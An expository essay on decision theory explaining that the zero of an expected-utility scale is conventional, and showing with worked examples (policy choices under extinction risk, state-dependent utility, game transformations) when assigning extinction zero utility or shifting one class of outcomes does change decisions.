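# Assigning zero utility to extinction or another class of outcomes: what it means and when it changes decisions

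## Utility functions and why their zero is a free choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its choices will lead to. The standard method is to give each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and pick the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Analysts who apply this method to very large risks must assign a utility to human extinction, and they often choose zero. The same choice comes up for one person's death and, in ethics, for a world that contains nobody.

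If utilities only represent an agent's preferences among risky options, their zero is arbitrary, like 0 °C, and assigning zero to extinction does not by itself express any view about how bad extinction would be. This follows from a theorem with a short proof. The zero does matter if the person then changes the utilities of the other outcomes but not that of extinction, assigns one utility to outcomes of unequal value, or follows a rule in which zero itself has a role. Each of these departs from something the theorem assumes.

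### Outcomes, lotteries and preferences

An outcome is one way things may turn out, described in enough detail to cover everything the agent cares about. A lottery (some authors write "prospect") is a list of possible outcomes with probabilities that add up to one. A certain outcome is a lottery with a single entry of probability one. Lotteries can also have other lotteries as prizes, and the ordinary rules of probability reduce these to a single list of outcomes. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives an example with three outcomes, in which a 60% chance of playing the lottery (0.7, 0.3, 0) and a 40% chance of playing (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) is equivalent to the single lottery (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

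Preference is a comparison between lotteries. Given two of them, an agent may prefer one or be indifferent. A utility function u assigns a number to each outcome, and the expected utility of a lottery p is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

EU(p) = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. She assigns a utility of 10 to staying dry without an umbrella, 5 to staying dry with one, and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella has a utility of 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it behind has an expected utility of 0.6·0 + 0.4·10 = 4, so she should take it.

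Writers have disagreed about what utility numbers measure. For the classic utilitarians Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick, utility was pleasure or happiness, so the obvious candidate for zero is a state with no pleasure or pain. Most decision theorists now treat utility as a measure of preference, so a higher number for one outcome means only that the agent prefers it. The philosopher John Broome interprets the numbers as representing which outcomes are objectively better, which suits questions about extinction, where the preferences may not belong to anyone in particular. The mathematics is the same for preference and objective betterness, and neither determines which outcome has zero utility.

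### The axioms and the theorem

Nothing so far justifies taking an average. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern supplied a justification in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They started from preferences alone, with no numbers attached to the outcomes, and imposed four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
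- Transitivity: an agent who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, finds A at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a chance of A, with C otherwise, is at least as good as the same chance of B, with C otherwise.

For a finite set of outcomes, an agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility. This function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, which means that any other function whose expected value gives the same ranking has the form a·u + b, where a and b are constants and a is positive. Li has written the axioms and the proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each inference.

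Continuity is one of two axioms with well-known critics. It implies that, for any terrible outcome, an agent would accept some small enough chance of it in exchange for a modest gain. Many people object that they would not take any risk of death for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* answers that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. This reply is persuasive for one person's death, but someone may accept it there and still reject it for extinction. An agent that wants an ordinary gain but would not accept any chance of extinction to get it, however small, violates continuity. No utility function of this kind represents such an agent, so the question of whether to assign extinction zero or another number does not arise.

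The economist Maurice Allais raised the objection to independence. In his example, people choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble on a draw from 100 tickets, which pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many take the certain sum. If the $2,400 on tickets 35 to 100 is replaced with nothing in both options, many people switch to the gamble, although both options changed in the same way. The first choice requires 0.34·u($2,400) to exceed 0.01·u($0) + 0.33·u($2,500), and the second requires the reverse. No utility function satisfies both, wherever its zero lies. Theorists still dispute whether such people are irrational, but the zero is a free choice for agents who do satisfy the axioms.

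### Building a utility function from gambles

The proof that a utility function exists also shows how to construct one. It assigns 1 to the best outcome in the set and 0 to the worst, assuming the agent is not indifferent between them. (If it is, every outcome is equally good and any constant function will do.) For every other outcome x, u(x) is the probability α at which the agent is indifferent between having x for certain and a gamble with chance α of the best outcome and 1 − α of the worst. Continuity guarantees that such an α exists, and it is unique because the agent prefers gambles with a higher chance of the best outcome.

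Averages of these numbers also rank lotteries in the agent's order of preference. To see why, take any lottery and replace each outcome with the gamble that the agent finds equally good. By independence, each replacement leaves the agent indifferent. The lottery now has only two final prizes, the best outcome and the worst, and the total chance of the best one is p₁·α₁ + p₂·α₂ + … + pₙ·αₙ, which is the lottery's expected utility. Since the agent prefers more chance of the best outcome to less, it prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility.

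This recipe assigns zero to the worst outcome for convenience. If extinction is the worst outcome in the set, it gets 0 whether it is slightly or vastly worse than the next-worst outcome. The size of that gap affects the numbers assigned to the other outcomes.

### Why any two scales differ by a·u + b

Suppose some other function v represents the same preferences. The agent is indifferent between x and its gamble, so v must give the two the same expected utility:

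v(x) = α·v(best) + (1 − α)·v(worst) = [v(best) − v(worst)]·α + v(worst)

But α is u(x), so v(x) = a·u(x) + b, where a is v(best) − v(worst) and b is v(worst). The constant a is positive because v(best) is greater than v(worst), and neither constant depends on x.

Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, proves the same thing for two arbitrary scales U and V without assuming that either runs from 0 to 1. Pick any two outcomes x and y, with x preferred to y. Then V = a·U + b, where

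a = [V(x) − V(y)] / [U(x) − U(y)]

b = [U(x)·V(y) − U(y)·V(x)] / [U(x) − U(y)]

Denti's method also works without a best or worst outcome. If a third outcome z is better than x, then x lies between z and y and is as good as some gamble between them, so the same algebra applies. This is useful when the outcomes have no upper or lower limit.

The converse is a one-line check. Replace u with a·u + b in the expected utility of a lottery p:

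p₁·[a·u(x₁) + b] + … + pₙ·[a·u(xₙ) + b] = a·EU(p) + b·(p₁ + … + pₙ) = a·EU(p) + b

Every lottery's expected utility changes in the same way, so the difference between any two lotteries p and q becomes a·[EU(p) − EU(q)]. If a is positive, this difference keeps its sign and the ranking stays the same.

This argument relies on two assumptions. The first is that the probabilities of each lottery add up to one, so b is added in full to every option's score and cancels when we compare them. It would be enough for all options to have the same total weight. If the weights of one option added up to 1 and those of another to 0.9, adding 100 to every utility would raise the first score by 100 and the second by 90, which could reverse the ranking. The second assumption is that b is the same for all outcomes. With a separate constant for each outcome, the leftover term would be the average constant, p₁·b₁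 + … + pₙ·bₙ, which can differ between options with different probabilities. Adding something to every outcome except extinction can therefore change the ranking.

### One traveller on two scales

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the theorem with holidays. A traveller likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok more and Cardiff most, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a 75% chance of Cardiff and a 25% chance of Amsterdam. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok has to be 0.75. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok has to be 4, three quarters of the way up. The second scale is 4·u + 1. Two further gambles show the traveller's choices coming out the same on both:

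| Option | Scale u | Scale 4·u + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0 | 1 |
| Bangkok | 0.75 | 4 |
| Cardiff | 1 | 5 |
| 80% Cardiff, 20% Amsterdam | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| 70% Cardiff, 30% Amsterdam | 0.7 | 3.8 |

On either scale, the traveller prefers the 80% gamble to Bangkok, and Bangkok to the 70% gamble. The 80% gamble's margin over Bangkok grows from 0.05 to 0.2, but this increase has no significance. We could also subtract 0.75 from every utility on the first scale, which would put Bangkok at 0 and Amsterdam at −0.75. This wouldn't mean that the traveller had come to dislike Amsterdam. The same arithmetic applies if extinction replaces Amsterdam. Its utility can be 0, 1 or −0.75, as long as all the other utilities are adjusted in the same way.

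An arithmetic error in Li's paper shows how a small change to one utility can change which gambles a person prefers. Li gives Paris the utility 1, Rome 0.7 and a remote village 0, and then rescales by multiplying by a = 4 and adding b = 1. Paris becomes 5 and the village 1, so Rome should become 3.8, but the paper has 3.5. With that number, Rome is worth a 62.5% chance of Paris (with the village otherwise) instead of a 70% chance. Someone choosing between Rome and a 65% chance of Paris would therefore choose Rome on the first scale and the gamble on the second. The error is in an illustration and does not affect the theorem.

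### "Twice as good"

Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by how their numbers can be changed without making them less useful. His example of an interval scale was temperature in Centigrade or Fahrenheit. On such a scale, one can multiply every number by a positive constant and add any constant. Stevens wrote that the zero of an interval scale is "a matter of convention or convenience". Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility is also measured on an interval scale.

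"Twice" therefore has no meaning on either. The Celsius reading on a 30 °C day is twice that on a 15 °C day, but the Fahrenheit readings are 86 and 59. Cardiff's utility is a third higher than Bangkok's on the traveller's first scale (1 against 0.75) and a quarter higher on the second (5 against 4). *Terminology suggestion*, an online forum post, proposed saying "degrees utility" instead of "utils", because "utils" sounds like an amount of stuff that one could double or add up. One commenter objected that decision theorists routinely add utilities. The reply was that they add utilities multiplied by weights that sum to one. If x and y are utilities, x/3 + 2y/3 is also a utility on the same scale, whereas x + y corresponds to different outcomes depending on where the zero is set.

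The comparison with temperature is imperfect, as the post concedes, because physicists eventually found an absolute zero of temperature. An absolute zero of utility would have to come from something other than the agent's preferences among lotteries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an option has no absolute utility without further assumptions. Anyone who treats the zero assigned to extinction as more than a convention is making such an assumption and needs to argue for it.

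Ratios of differences do have a meaning, because subtracting one utility from another removes b, and dividing one difference by another removes a. For the traveller, the step from Bangkok to Cardiff is a third as large as the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok on both scales (0.25 against 0.75 on the first, 1 against 3 on the second). Arbital's *Utility function* describes an agent who assigns 0 to no ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 8 to chocolate, and explains that these numbers mean only that the step from vanilla to chocolate is 60% as large as the step from no ice cream to vanilla.

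The agent's choices support such a claim. If a middle outcome is exactly as good as a gamble with chance p of the top outcome and 1 − p of the bottom one, the upper step divided by the lower step equals (1 − p)/p. In the ice cream example, the agent is indifferent between vanilla and a gamble with a 62.5% chance of chocolate, so the ratio is 0.375/0.625, or 0.6. The agent therefore prefers vanilla to a 50% chance of chocolate but prefers a 70% chance of chocolate to vanilla. These preferences would not change if we added 5 to all three utilities or multiplied them all by 12.

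People who call one thing twice as good as another often have a baseline in mind, and the remark makes sense once they name it. Compared with no ice cream, chocolate is a gain of 8 and vanilla a gain of 5, so chocolate's gain is 1.6 times vanilla's, which is a ratio of differences. Similarly, if someone who calls one future a thousand times as good as another means that it is a thousand times as far above extinction, the claim implies which gambles with extinction are worth taking.

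### Ordinal scales and ratio scales

An interval scale is stronger than an ordinal scale and weaker than a ratio scale. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers matters. The Mohs scale, for example, gives topaz a higher number (8) than talc (1) because topaz scratches talc. Any increasing transformation would preserve that order, so one could replace each hardness H with 5·H + 17, or with 36 raised to the power H. Ordinal utility is enough for an agent that always knows what each option will bring, because it only has to choose the highest-ranked option.

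Under risk, the order of the utilities is not enough to determine the best choice. If the walker's utilities change from 10, 5 and 0 to 8, 4 and 2, dry with free hands is still best and wet is still worst. But taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4, while leaving it has 0.6·2 + 0.4·8 = 4.4, so leaving it is now the better choice. The choice changes because the step from the middle outcome to the best used to equal the step from the worst to the middle, and now it is twice as large. Li remarks in passing that utility is an ordinal concept, which is true in the older economics of choice without risk but too weak for the utility function in Li's own theorem.

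On a ratio scale, such as length, the zero is fixed and only the unit is free. Multiplying every length in inches by 2.54 converts it to centimetres and preserves the scale. Adding 7 to every length does not, because the length of two rods laid end to end would no longer equal the sum of their separate lengths. Stevens also classed periods of time and plain counting as ratio scales. He observed that a scale is not a ratio scale if one may add a constant to every value, and not even an interval scale if it still serves its purpose after one squares or cubes the values. The number of people alive after extinction is zero on a ratio scale, where zero means none. This does not fix the zero of a utility function, which is a different scale, though the two zeros are easy to confuse.

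An analyst using an interval scale can freely choose the utilities of exactly two outcomes, a step called normalisation. For example, the analyst may set extinction at 0 and a flourishing future at 1, though any other two numbers in the same order would do. Any further utility is a claim about how good an outcome is relative to those two, not a convention, so it can be disputed. If the analyst gives a stagnant but surviving future 0.9, they are claiming that this future for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a 90% chance of flourishing and a 10% chance of extinction.

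Changing the utility numbers is also different from changing the outcomes. Goodsell (2025), in *Symmetries of Value*, illustrates this with four outcomes on a line: Death at the bottom, Coal a quarter of the way up, Cake halfway and Heaven at the top. Replacing a utility function U with 0.5·U + 1 gives the same four outcomes new numbers. Replacing Death with Bread, Coal with Cake, Cake with Pie and Heaven with an Earthly Utopia gives the agent different outcomes to choose between, even if they are spaced in the same proportions. With the same spacing, an agent who maximizes expected utility still chooses in the same pattern. For gambles with infinitely many outcomes, whose average utility may not exist, Goodsell treats the claim that the pattern stays the same as a separate axiom, one that does not follow from the uniqueness theorem.

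A loss common to all futures can be left out of the calculation only if it lowers the utility of every outcome by the same amount. The free choice of zero does not remove this condition, because such a loss changes the outcomes themselves, while moving the zero changes only the numbers assigned to them. A disease that made every future life a little worse would fail the condition, because it would leave the value of extinction unchanged.

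## Moving one class of outcomes is not a change of scale

The forum post *Quick puzzle about utility functions under affine transformations* describes an agent with a utility of 3 for vanilla ice cream and 8 for chocolate. The agent prefers a 50% chance of chocolate to vanilla for certain, because 0.5·8 = 4 is more than 3. Adding a constant to the utilities is a positive affine transformation, which should leave every preference unchanged. But adding 4 to both raises vanilla to 7 and chocolate to 12, and the agent now seems to prefer vanilla, because 0.5·12 = 6 is less than 7.

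The contradiction arises because the puzzle leaves out a third outcome. Half the time the gamble yields no ice cream, and the calculation leaves the utility of this outcome at 0 when it should also have risen by 4. With that correction, the gamble is worth 0.5·12 + 0.5·4 = 8, against 7 for vanilla, so it still leads by 1. One commenter took the gamble to be an even chance of chocolate or vanilla. That different gamble has no unlisted outcome, so it beats vanilla on both scales, by 5.5 to 3 and by 9.5 to 7.

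Adding 4 to the utilities of vanilla and chocolate but leaving "neither" at 0 describes a different agent. With the original utilities of 0 for neither, 3 for vanilla and 8 for chocolate, the agent is indifferent between vanilla and a 37.5% chance (3/8) of chocolate, with neither otherwise. With utilities of 0, 7 and 12, the chance has to be 58.3% (7/12), so the second agent is much keener to avoid getting nothing. Another commenter advised against using intuition on fewer than three outcomes, and proposed dividing the gain from neither to chocolate by the gain from neither to vanilla. This ratio is 2.67 for utilities of 0, 3 and 8 and also for 4, 7 and 12, but it is 1.71 for 0, 7 and 12.

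Extinction is just as easy to overlook when its utility is zero, because it then adds nothing to the expected utility. An analyst can leave it out of the sum, later revise all the other utilities, and forget to revise the utility of extinction.

### How a shift changes the gap between two options

Let E be a class of outcomes, and let P(E|a) be the probability that the outcome falls in E if the agent chooses option a. Add a constant k to the utility of every outcome in E and leave the rest alone. The expected utility of a rises by k·P(E|a), and that of another option b rises by k·P(E|b). Subtracting one from the other gives

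new gap = old gap + k·[P(E|a) − P(E|b)]

In the ice-cream puzzle, E contains vanilla and chocolate. The gamble has a 0.5 chance of ending in E, while choosing vanilla for certain always ends in E. The gamble's expected utility was originally 1 higher than vanilla's, so adding 4 to the utilities in E changes the difference to 1 + 4·(0.5 − 1) = −1. This matches the faulty calculation, which gives 6 for the gamble and 7 for vanilla.

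If every option gives E the same probability, the bracket is zero for every pair, and no value of k changes any ranking. If two options give E different probabilities, the gap between them rises or falls in a straight line as k changes, so it passes through zero exactly once, at

k* = [EU(b) − EU(a)] / [P(E|a) − P(E|b)]

Option a is better on one side of this value and option b on the other. In the ice cream example, k* = (3 − 4)/(0.5 − 1) = 2. Adding 2 to both flavours puts vanilla at 5 and chocolate at 10, while getting neither stays at 0, and the agent is then indifferent between vanilla and the gamble. Adding more than 2 makes vanilla the better choice, whereas subtracting from both flavours would increase the gamble's lead.

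Raising the utility of every outcome in E by k has the same effect on choices as lowering the utility of everything outside E by k. The two resulting utility functions differ by k on every outcome, and adding a constant to every outcome doesn't change any choice. For example, adding 200 to every future in which humanity survives has the same effect on choices as subtracting 200 from extinction.

Shifting a single class is also a change of scale in one case, when all the outcomes in E have one utility and all the outcomes outside it have another. There are then in effect only two outcomes, and any two numbers in the same order represent them equally well. If the only outcomes in the puzzle had been chocolate at 8 and no ice cream at 0, raising chocolate to 12 would have been the same as multiplying both utilities by 1.5. With vanilla included, the shift is not a change of scale, because vanilla's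 position between the other two carries information and the shift changes that position.

### Two policies with different extinction risks

Suppose a government must choose between a risky policy and a safe one. The risky policy has a probability p₁ of causing extinction, and the safe policy has a lower probability p₂. Let V₁ and V₂ be the expected utilities of the two policies if humanity survives, and let e be the extinction value. Then

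EU(risky) = (1 − p₁)·V₁ + p₁·e

EU(safe) = (1 − p₂)·V₂ + p₂·e

Setting these equal and solving for e gives the threshold value:

e* = [(1 − p₂)·V₂ − (1 − p₁)·V₁] / (p₁ − p₂)

The risky policy is better if e is above e*, and the safe policy is better if e is below it.

Suppose the risky policy has an extinction risk of 0.10 and a survival value of 100, and the safe policy has a risk of 0.02 and a survival value of 90. The two policies have equal expected utility when the utility of extinction is e* = (88.2 − 90)/0.08 = −22.5. With extinction at 0, the risky policy is ahead by 1.8. The table gives the expected utilities after adding 200 to the survival values alone, and after adding 200 to every outcome, including extinction.

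| Utilities | Risky policy | Safe policy | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival 100 or 90, extinction 0 | 90 | 88.2 | Risky |
| Survival 300 or 290, extinction 0 | 270 | 284.2 | Safe |
| Survival 300 or 290, extinction 200 | 290 | 288.2 | Risky |

The safe policy gains more from the first change because it has a 98% chance of receiving the extra 200, while the risky policy has only a 90% chance. Its expected utility therefore rises by 16 more than the risky policy's, which outweighs the 1.8 by which it trailed. Any addition over 22.5 would have reversed the ranking. Adding 200 to the survival values raises the threshold e* from −22.5 to 177.5, so extinction at 0 is now below the threshold instead of above it. If the utility of extinction also rises by 200, it stays 22.5 above the threshold.

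A threshold of −22.5 has no meaning apart from the numbers 100 and 90 that fix the scale. To remove the scale, let G be the gap between the two survival values, V₁ − V₂, and let L be the loss from the safe policy's survival value to extinction, V₂ − e. When G is positive, the risky policy is better if

L/G < (1 − p₁)/(p₁ − p₂)

The right-hand side is 0.90/0.08 = 11.25, so the government should take the risk if the loss in going from the safe future to extinction is less than 11.25 times the gain in going from the safe future to the risky one. If extinction is worth 0, the safe future 90 and the risky future 100, the loss is 9 times the gain. Adding 200 to only the two survival values raises this ratio to 29, above the 11.25 threshold, while adding 200 to all three values leaves it at 9.

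Adding 200 to the survival values is right if the model left out something worth 200 in every surviving future, such as the lives of later generations, and extinction would destroy it. The analyst should then switch to the safe policy, but it would be a mistake to call the addition a change of scale. It would also be a mistake to leave the benefit out because every surviving future has it, just as it was a mistake to leave out the disease that made every future life a little worse.

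The threshold also depends on the difference between the two risks. If the risky policy's chance of extinction were 0.021 instead of 0.10, the loss would have to be 979 times the gain before the safe policy became better, and e* would be −9,700. If the risks were equal, there would be no threshold, because both policies would have the same term p·e and the one with the higher survival value would be better whatever e is.

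### Which choices reveal the value of extinction

If two options carry the same risk of extinction, we can't learn how bad a person takes extinction to be from their choice between them, however many such choices we observe. Suppose one option has a value of 100 if extinction is avoided, the other has a value of 90, and both carry a 2% risk of extinction. The person would choose the first whether extinction had a utility of 0, minus a million or even 95. Most everyday decisions are of this kind or very close to it.

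An observer who knows a person's probabilities and survival values can use a choice that changes the probability of extinction to put a bound on that person's extinction value. If the person takes the risky policy in the example, their extinction value is at least −22.5. Suppose they then choose the safe policy over one with the same survival value of 100 but an extinction risk of 0.20. The threshold for this choice is (88.2 − 80)/0.18, or about 45.6, so their extinction value lies between −22.5 and 45.6. Further choices would narrow the range, but a finite number of strict preferences can't determine an exact value. In Arbital's ice-cream example, an agent with a utility of 8.1 for chocolate would rank the three gambles in the same order as one with a utility of 8.

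A person may also say how bad they think extinction would be. As a claim about utility, this statement also applies to choices involving extinction risks that they have not yet faced.

### A separate zero for each state of the world

The range from −22.5 to 45.6 depends on knowing the person's probabilities. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences. In his framework, an agent chooses between acts, each of which specifies a consequence for every possible state of the world. The agent's choice does not affect which state is true.

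This last assumption allows the zero of utility to be set separately in each state. If π(s) is the agent's probability for state s, adding a constant k(s) to all the utilities in that state raises the expected utility of every act by π(s)·k(s), so the gap between any two acts stays the same. This is the earlier result in the case where P(E|a) and P(E|b) are equal by assumption. Economists call utility "state-dependent" when the utility of a consequence varies with the state in which it occurs. Adding a constant that varies by state in this way does not affect choices between acts.

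Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, works through an example that goes back to correspondence between the economist Robert Aumann and Savage. The economist Jacques Drèze later published some of their letters, including Aumann's *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). Mr Smith is a surgeon whose wife faces an operation that will either kill or cure her. He knows the procedure, and she wants to know what he thinks of her chances. A decision theorist tries to find out by offering him bets on the result. If she lives, his utility for winning x dollars is x. If she dies, nothing will matter to him, and his utility is a constant c, whatever he wins.

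Suppose he thinks the two results are equally likely. A bet that pays $100 if she lives has an expected utility of 0.5·100 + 0.5·c, and one that pays $100 if she dies has 0.5·0 + 0.5·c. He prefers the first by 50, whatever c is. If he gave her only a 1% chance of living, he would still prefer it, by 1. He is also indifferent between $100 if she dies and nothing, which under Savage's method means that he considers her death impossible. Baccelli calls an event "cognitively null" if the agent gives it zero probability and "conatively null" if the agent does not care what they receive when it happens. We cannot tell from Mr Smith's bets which of these applies to her death. We also cannot tell how bad her death would be for him, since c could be 0 or −1,000, or even 1,000, which would put her death above every result in which she lives.

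Bets on human extinction are an extreme case of the same problem, because nobody would be left to collect the winnings. So if someone refuses to bet on extinction, that is no evidence that they think it is unlikely or would be bad.

The unit of utility can also vary between states without affecting a person's bets in any way that reveals it. In another of Baccelli's versions, Mr Smith would carry on after his wife's death but enjoy everything half as much, so winning x dollars would have a utility of x/2. If he thinks she is equally likely to live or die, a dollar paid only if she lives adds 0.5 to his expected utility, and a dollar paid only if she dies adds 0.25. He would therefore bet exactly like a man who would enjoy money equally in both states and gives her a two-thirds chance of living. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane discussed this form of the problem in *State-Dependent Utilities*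 (1990), one of the few treatments that Baccelli cites. In general, preferences between acts stay the same if one divides the utilities in a state by any positive number, multiplies that state's probability by the same number, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

Bets can detect a change in the shape of the utility function. Suppose Mrs Smith has a 50% probability of dying, and her death would make her husband more cautious with money. His utility for x dollars might then be x if she lives and the square root of x if she dies. He would rather win a $100 prize on an event that has a 10% probability and happens only if she lives (0.1·100 = 10) than on her death (0.5·10 = 5). With a $9 prize, he would rather bet on her death (1.5 against 0.9). No single set of probabilities fits both choices if his utility for money is assumed to be the same in both states, so the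 bets show that the method has failed. A hidden constant produces no such inconsistency, so the method gives a wrong answer that the bets can't expose.

Savage's approach gives the states a common zero and unit by treating a consequence as equally good in every state. It therefore needs acts that have the same consequence in every state, which can be hard to make sense of. *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* (Schipper 2016) quotes Aumann's complaint to Savage that one could construct nonsensical acts such as "You get sunshine if it rains". An act that gives a person a pleasant retirement in the state where humanity is extinct makes no more sense. If we allow only acts that make sense, there may be only one possible consequence in that state, and then every act has that consequence there.

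An expected utility maximizer can ignore a state in which all acts have the same consequence. Schipper shows that an agent who follows maxmin expected utility cannot always do so. Such an agent considers several probability distributions and judges each act by its lowest expected utility among them. Schipper's example has three states. Act a yields 132, 0 and −36, and act b yields 36, 60 and −36. The agent considers two distributions, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). Act a has expected values of 32 and 24, and act b has 20 and 30. The worst cases are 24 for a and 20 for b, so the agent chooses a. Without the third state, the distributions become (1/2, 1/2) and (1/3, 2/3), the worst cases are 44 for a and 48 for b, and the agent chooses b.

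The value of the third state also affects this agent's choice. If both acts yielded more than 12 there instead of −36, the agent would switch to b. The worst case for a gives the third state a probability of 1/4 and the worst case for b gives it 1/3, so the bracket in the formula for the gap is −1/12 instead of zero. Adding 48 to the third state's value then removes a's lead of 4. The rule that a state's constant makes no difference therefore holds only if the agent uses a single probability distribution and the acts don't change the state's probability.

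### When the agent can influence the state

The decision theorist could learn more about c by finding out whether Mr Smith would want his wife to have a different operation with other odds. That choice changes the probability of her death, so c no longer cancels. Drèze (1987), in *Espérance morale avec risque moral*, studied agents who can influence the events they bet on, which economists call moral hazard. His example is an Olympic archer who is indifferent between staking $100 on winning, on losing and on the toss of a coin. The archer might not be indifferent if the prize were $100,000, because the prize can affect the probability of the event: if he had bet on losing, he could aim to miss. The event can also affect the utility of the prize, since winning might turn a contented sports teacher into a rich manufacturer of sports equipment who feels differently about money.

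Drèze proposed a test for whether an archer would adjust his aim to suit whichever result earns him a prize. The archer learns that a coin toss will decide whether he gets $100,000 for winning a contest or for losing it, and is asked whether he wants the toss before or after the contest. If he insists on having it before, he presumably means to aim accordingly. Drèze listed the agent's own survival over some period among the events that unobserved behaviour can influence.

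Influence over events may also reveal utilities that bets do not. Drèze and the economist Aldo Rustichini claimed in 2004 that choices determine the zeros and units of utility in the different states if and only if the agent believes they can influence the probability of every state. *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) shows that this is not quite enough. In its counterexample, the agent can change the probability of each of three states, but the first and third are always equally probable. If we double the first state's utilities and halve its probability, and cut the third state's utilities to two thirds while raising its probability by half, all the agent's choices stay the same.

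Choices can leave the zeros undetermined in the same way, even if we know the probabilities. If the first and third states have the same probability p under each option, adding k to the utility of the first and subtracting k from that of the third changes every option's expected utility by p·k − p·k = 0. Suppose that every available policy made extinction by war exactly as likely as extinction by pandemic. A person's choices between these policies could reveal the average utility of the two kinds of extinction, but not whether the person thought one of them worse. Determining the zeros therefore requires more than influence over every state. The agent must have access to as many linearly independent probability distributions as there are states, so that nothing ties the states' probabilities together except that they add up to one.

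### Games in which an opponent moves

When two players in a game move simultaneously and cannot communicate, the opponent's move is like a state of the world to each player, who cannot change its probability. In *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best-Response Sets*, Tewolde and Conitzer (2024) give the example of adding $10 to all of player 1's payoffs when player 2 plays a third strategy. Player 1's best responses stay the same because player 1's choice does not affect whether the $10 is added. They also stay the same if a different constant is added for each of the opponent's moves and all of player 1's payoffs are multiplied by the same positive number. If no player's best responses change, the game's Nash equilibria don't change either, because a Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'.

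Tewolde and Conitzer also proved a converse. They considered transformations that replace each payoff with a function of that payoff, which may differ between players and between combinations of moves. Such a transformation preserves the Nash equilibria of every game only if it has the form just described, with one positive multiplier per player and added constants that depend only on the other players' moves. An early step of the proof shows why a constant can't depend on the player's own move. In a game where each player's payoff is the same whatever anyone does, every strategy is a best response. If the transformation adds more to a player's payoff for one strategy than for another, the first becomes strictly better and the equilibria change.

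If a disaster depends on both players' moves, setting its utility to zero without adjusting the other payoffs can therefore change the equilibrium. Suppose two countries can each stand firm or yield. A country gets 4 if it stands firm and the other yields, 3 if both yield, 1 if it alone yields, and 0 if both stand firm, which causes a war that kills everyone. In the equilibrium where both countries choose at random, each stands firm with probability 1/2, so the chance of war is 1/4. Adding 10 to both of a country's payoffs when the other stands firm doesn't change this equilibrium. But if we add 10 to every payoff except the one for war, a country is indifferent between standing firm and yielding only when the other stands firm with probability 1/12, so the chance of war in this equilibrium falls to 1/144.

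The theorem covers transformations that must work in every game, but others can work in a particular game. Tewolde and Conitzer cite an example by Liu (1996) in which player 1 has three strategies and player 2 has two. Player 1's payoffs are (6, 0) for the first strategy, (0, 6) for the second and (4, 4) for the third. Changing the second to (2, 5) is not a positive affine transformation, yet player 1's best responses stay the same. The second strategy is still best exactly when player 2 plays their first strategy with probability at most 1/3.

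Shifting the utilities of one class of outcomes can also leave a particular decision unchanged. In the two-policy example, adding 10 to both survival values while keeping extinction at 0 reduces the risky policy's lead from 1.8 to 1.0, so the government should still choose it. If the risky policy's chance of extinction were 0.11 instead of 0.10, its lead would start at 0.8, and adding 10 to both survival values would put the safe policy ahead by 0.1.

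## What a zero for extinction can stand for

An analyst who assigns extinction a utility of 0 may be expressing a belief, for example that extinction is the worst thing that could happen, or that it is no worse than the present. Such beliefs compare extinction with something else, so a choice between the two can test them. The analyst may also be using 0 without making any claim about extinction.

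| What the zero means | What the speaker must also believe | A choice that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| A bare label | Nothing further | None |
| The worst possible outcome | Every future with survivors is at least as good as extinction | Extinction, or the most miserable future with survivors |
| As good as the status quo | Extinction would be no worse than the present continuing | Whether to pay a small sum to reduce the risk of extinction |
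| As good as an empty world | A history that ends in extinction is no better or worse than no history at all | Only an imaginary one, because nobody can undo the past |
| No difference made to the world | A future to which humanity adds nothing on balance is as good as extinction | Extinction, or a future of that kind |

In every row except the first, the belief is about how extinction compares with other outcomes. Someone who thinks extinction is as good as the status quo could assign both a utility of 50 and hold the same belief.

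### Extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill use the zero as a label. They ask how much of the value within its reach humanity would achieve if it survived. They assume that the ranking of prospects from better to worse satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, then stipulate that extinction has a value of 0 and a best feasible future has a value of 1. They define extinction as the human population falling to zero with no morally valuable successor, and a best feasible future as one at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of the ways things could go.

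With both ends of the scale fixed, the value v(F) of any other future F is the probability p at which F is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of the best feasible future and probability 1 − p of extinction. If v(F) is 0.5, getting F for certain is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction, so F is as much better than extinction as the best feasible future is better than F. A value of 0.5 does not mean that F would be half as pleasant as the best feasible future, have half as many people, or have a 50% chance of happening.

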